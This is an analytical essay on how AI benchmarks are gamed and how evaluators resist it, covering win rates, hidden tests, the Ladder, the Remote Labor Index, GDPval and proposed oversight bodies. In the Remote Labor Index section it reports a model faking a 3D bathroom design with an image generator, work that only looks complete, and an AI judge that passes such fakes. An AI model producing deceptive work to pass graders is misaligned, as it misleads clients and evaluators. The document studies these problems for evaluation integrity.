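Win rates are more resistant because they ignore the size of a lead. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 10 points over ten tasks, or 100 points in total. Raising three of its scores from 60 to 100 adds 120 points and puts its average ahead. Under win rates, a perfect score on those three tasks counts the same as a narrow lead, and the model still trails on the other seven.

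Adding tasks therefore makes a benchmark harder to game if each task takes separate work to exploit, but it helps much less if the answers to the whole benchmark leak together. It also gives less protection against a model already close to the top. When models are ranked by average score, three of the 22 models on MMLU could have reached first place by training on five subjects or fewer.

One weakness of win rates is that they depend on which other models take part. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example in which nine tasks each rank models A, B and C, and then model D enters.

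| Number of tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A and B tie with ten wins each when D is left out. Adding D gives B 19 wins and A 16, although the results between A and B are the same on every task. D loses to B on every task, so the company that made B could break the tie by entering a weaker version of its own model, without changing the test questions.

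Zhang and Hardt connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that builds an overall ranking from only the tasks' rankings can meet three conditions for every possible pattern of results: it doesn't simply follow one task, it puts one model above another whenever every task does, and its order of any two models doesn't depend on which other models are included.

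The theorem doesn't apply to average scores, since adding D can't change the averages of A and B. But averages are sensitive to how widely scores on each task are spread. Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This leaves the models in the same order on that task but narrows the gaps between them, which has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight.

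The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more such changes could alter the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.96 on one measure of how much the ranking changed and 0.77 on another. On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the task rankings differed a lot, one model could move 86% of the length of the ranking. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, the largest move was 33%. A computer searched for the most disruptive changes, so ordinary revisions should alter the ranking less. Still, because models have different strengths, a benchmark with varied tasks provides more information about them but a less stable total score.

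Despite the trade-off, some rankings are not arbitrary. On both MMLU and BBH, Gordienko and colleagues found one model that, compared with each of its rivals in turn, won on more tasks than it lost. Anyone who cared about most of the tasks could reasonably rank that model first.

Leaving out the total only postpones the problem, because a company that wants one model, or an employer with one vacancy, eventually has to weigh the scores against each other. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) instead proposes minimum scores, so that a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every area. This stops a developer from making up for a serious weakness by improving a strength. But someone still has to set the thresholds, and a model that is good enough is more likely to fail by chance when it has to pass several tests. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, it will pass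 all ten only 60% of the time.

A profile can even make it easier for developers to advertise their models. Suppose ten equally good models are scored on 18 unrelated scales. Each model has a 10% chance of coming first on any one scale, so its chance of coming first on at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Most of the developers could then advertise that their model ranks first on some ability.

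Profiles probably resist gaming best when users want different things. If half of a developer's customers care about programming and half about translation, drilling for a programming test will impress only the first group. But if they all read the same website that publishes a total score, the developer has a reason to drill for that total.

### What a second axis reveals

When models have two scores, people who weight the scores differently can still often agree on which model to choose, because one model may be better on both. If the two scores are unrelated, this happens for half of all pairs of models. With 18 unrelated scores, one model is better on all of them in only about one pair in 131,000. Real abilities are correlated, which makes agreement more common, but people will still agree on many more choices with a few well-chosen scores than with a long profile.

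A good second axis measures what someone could sacrifice to raise the first score. Cost is useful because developers can raise a score by spending more on computation. Success on every try is useful because a model may get its best result only after repeated attempts. Plotting a model's safety score against its needless refusals shows when a model is safe only because it refuses everything, but a model that has memorised the answers to both tests will still look excellent.

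## Hidden tests, changing tests and measures of real work

A model can't memorise answers to questions its developer has never seen, so many evaluators keep their tests secret or replace the questions regularly. Secrecy may also lead a developer to work on a wider range of skills. A published test that covers only programming and mathematics gives the developer no reason to improve the model's translation, but a secret test could, because it might include translation.

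### A game between an evaluator and a developer

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical game. The evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to society, but knows about only some of those tasks. It first announces how it will choose the test tasks and score the model. The developer then trains whichever model it expects to score highest. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

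If the evaluator announces the exact tasks in advance, the developer's reward depends only on those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test that omits some tasks can guarantee the best result for society. They do this by supposing that one omitted task matters a great deal and that a different model would do best on it. This is a worst case, since training for a published reading test may also improve a model's writing.

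Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a collection that the developer hasn't seen. To get the highest expected score, the developer weights each ability by how likely it thinks that ability is to be tested. The collection's actual contents don't affect this choice, because the developer can only guess at them. The developer may therefore work on translation even if the evaluator has never thought of testing it.

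For example, suppose users care equally about programming, mathematics and translation, but the evaluator has tasks only for the first two. The developer has 100 hours to divide among the abilities, and h hours spent on one produce a score of 10√h, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The developer maximizes its expected score by dividing the hours in proportion to the square of each ability's probability of being tested.

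| What the developer expects | Programming | Mathematics | Translation | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test without translation | 71 | 71 | 0 | 47 |
| Hidden test, 10% chance of translation | 70 | 70 | 16 | 52 |
| Hidden test, all three equally likely | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

In this example, users benefit if the developer has even a slight suspicion that translation might be tested. But this depends on diminishing returns. If every hour added the same number of points, the developer would spend all 100 hours on the ability it thought most likely to be tested.

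The developer also has to guess sensibly what the test will contain, since a developer who expected chess puzzles would train for chess. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and what matters, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. Secrecy therefore works best when developers know what matters and assume the evaluator knows it too. The first condition is plausible for large developers, which have their own private tests and more resources than most evaluators.

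### How a hidden test gives itself away

The developer in the table's last row prepares for translation questions that the tests never include. If the developer sees the tasks after each test, it will eventually notice that they are all about programming and mathematics.

Truong and colleagues calculate how much harm this can do if the developer starts with the right beliefs about what matters. Let F be the number of tasks in the world and m the number the developer has seen. Its new belief is a weighted average, with a weight of m/(m + F) on the tasks that have come up and F/(m + F) on its original belief. Society's loss is then at most

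4Bm / (m + F).

With 1,000 tasks in all and 10 on each weekly test, this limit is 15% of B after four weeks and 43% after twelve. It exceeds B after about 33 weeks, when m passes a third of F. The loss can never be larger than B, so the formula gives no useful limit from then on.

The test may still be useful at that point, because the formula gives only a loose upper limit. A slightly more careful version of the proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which extends the guarantee to 100 weeks. On the other hand, the weights assume that the developer holds its original belief as firmly as if it had already seen F tasks, and a less confident developer would learn faster.

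Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average is about 9.5 points over 10 tasks and 3 points over 100. Truong and colleagues offer a formula for the best compromise. With 1,000 tasks and an evaluator who corrects a tenth of the test's coverage each round, it gives about three tasks per round. The standard error would then be about 17 points, far too large to choose between leading models. The formula gives so few tasks because it adds the square of the standard error to the loss, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the square of 0.17 is only 0.03.

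A better remedy is to keep adding the kinds of task that the test lacks. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the general-knowledge test, and an evaluator who knew about only four of the eight skills involved. When the evaluator kept adding missing kinds of task, the loss rose at first and then fell, instead of continuing to grow. A real evaluator would have to find the gaps by reading users' complaints or reviewing what the test covers, and then write new tasks, which can be slow. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

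### Renewed questions, private tests and the Ladder

LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, updates its tasks every month using recent material, which makes memorised answers much less useful. But if the new questions are the same kind as the old ones, developers can still train for that kind, as they seem to have done for multiple-choice tests. Frequent updates also make scores from different months hard to compare unless the evaluator retests the older models.

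A private test can keep the same questions for longer, but somebody has to hold them, perhaps an outside organisation or a developer that competes on the test. An outsider testing a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so the test stays secret only if the developer does not keep and use them.

Scores can reveal something about the answers even if nobody leaks a question. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives participants the test items, keeps the answers secret and scores each submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant with no skill could exploit this on yes-or-no questions. She submits hundreds of sets of random answers and keeps the sets that score above 50%. Her final entry gives the answer that most of these sets gave to each question. Each set she kept is right slightly more often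 than it is wrong, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 400 random sets, her final entry should score about 57%, although she would still get only 50% on new questions.

Kaggle protects its final ranking by basing it on a separate part of the test, for which participants get no scores until the competition ends. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, also protects the running leaderboard. It shows a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A participant who submits random sets of answers would then learn very little from most of them. In the worst case, the error on Kaggle's leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies Kaggle's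 error by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.26.

Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method does little harm, but weak evidence that it helps, because the scores were barely inflated to begin with. Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test is often harmless because people only check whether their latest version clearly beats their best one, which has the same effect as the Ladder. That may partly explain why the ranking of ImageNet models held up so well.

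The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. With 27 accounts, as many as the private versions Meta had on Arena, the organiser would need about 27 times as many questions. The Ladder also doesn't hide what kind of task is on the test.

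The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the questions or the grading. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench by reading its tasks. If a secret test had as many faults, a developer would see only a low score and could not tell whether the model or the grader was wrong. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor read the test, or by publishing questions after retiring them so that others can check old scores. An evaluator who replaces questions quickly can publish the old ones sooner.

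### The Remote Labor Index

Evaluators can give models work that somebody has already paid a person to do, instead of writing test questions. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 such projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which built the index, keep 230 of the projects private and have published the other ten with the software for grading.

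An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if most of them judge that the agent met the brief at least as well as the freelancer did and that a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

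Some of the rise by July may have come from a better setup for the agents. An agent could now spend up to 24 hours on a project, and a second agent criticised its drafts. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The $150 budget is three quarters of what the median freelancer charged.

The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Random votes would, however, produce a majority in favour on only about 0.3% of projects. The agents' actual results ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, so the graders did tend to recognise the same successes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

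The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer. A time horizon like METR's therefore can't summarise these results, although it works reasonably well for software.

A developer could train for the index without seeing any of the private projects. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per sample, so a developer could buy 10,000 similar samples for about $410,000. Much of the resulting gain would be real, because the index is meant to measure the ability to do freelance work. But the index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues. As in the multitask model, rewarding the work it covers could draw effort away from the rest.

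A developer can also gain from work that only looks good. Graders spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, and some faults take longer to find. In one architectural project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

Automated grading would probably reward such fakes more. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models well, so it could help track progress, but training a model to pass it might produce more fakes.

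### GDPval and tests by employers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test of professional work that OpenAI built. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks. For these, experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's without being told which is which.

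In October 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5% that month. GDPval gives a model full instructions for one piece of work, while the index requires whole projects, many involving video or 3D design. "Real work" is therefore almost as vague as "reasoning", and a score depends heavily on which work the test's makers chose.

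A good test of real work takes a lot of time to grade. GDPval uses nine comparisons per task for each model, and each takes over an hour, so testing one model on the 220 public tasks requires about 2,000 hours of work by experts. OpenAI therefore also offers an automated grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with one another 71% of the time. That is decent for ordinary work, but agreement could drop once developers train models to score well with the grader, which the public tasks and grader make possible.

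Presentation matters on GDPval as well. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by instructing it, among other things, to check its layouts. This improvement helps anyone who needs readable slides, but it did not require a more capable model. The comparisons were also not fully blind, because Grok, xAI's model, sometimes named itself in its work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the results, although it reported that a competitor's model came first.

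An employer can instead test models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how models did on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met about 65% of the grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test in which none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The two results are compatible, because a report that misses a third of its requirements may be no use to an employer. Developers have little reason to train for one small employer's tasks, unless the scores become a popular benchmark. But the results are less informative for employers whose work is different.

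### Oversight as continuing inquiry

Since hidden tests leak and graders can be fooled, someone has to keep checking the tests. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, want to make this a central part of AI oversight. They propose a body that would mainly evaluate evaluations, regularly reviewing whether each benchmark still measures the ability or risk it was made for. A benchmark would expire unless it passed this review. Several evaluators with different incentives would do the testing.

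The reviewers compare the present situation with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a slightly misshapen mirror. A contractor had checked the mirror with a badly calibrated instrument, and nobody had made an effective independent check. For AI, they would look for warning signs such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, or benchmark gains that do not show up in practical use. Researchers made a similar check when they compared Texas's school test with NAEP.

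To make that comparison, reviewers need good evidence of what models do after release. The essay cites a NIST report from March 2026 which found that such monitoring still lacks agreed methods and a common vocabulary. The European Union's AI Act already requires some monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems, but Gasser and his co-authors point out that monitoring can become predictable too. Developers hold most records of how people use their models, so the new body would probably need a legal right to see them. It would also need money for expert graders and enough independence to retire a test on which powerful companies do well.

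The essay goes too far in treating the decay of measures as inevitable. The ranking of ImageNet models held up through years of competition, and evaluators should not retire a benchmark that still works just because it is old. Replacing tests too often would also interrupt the long trends that are hardest to distort, unless evaluators ran the old and new tests side by side for a while.

Gasser and his co-authors would rather specify who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence than set a fixed target score. This would make it easier to respond when a measure fails, but it would give developers more reason to influence the reviewers. A regulator would also still need some standard for refusing to allow a model's release. Reviewers could, however, keep a measure for research while advising against attaching rewards to it, as Duckworth and Yeager did with questionnaires about pupils'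 character.
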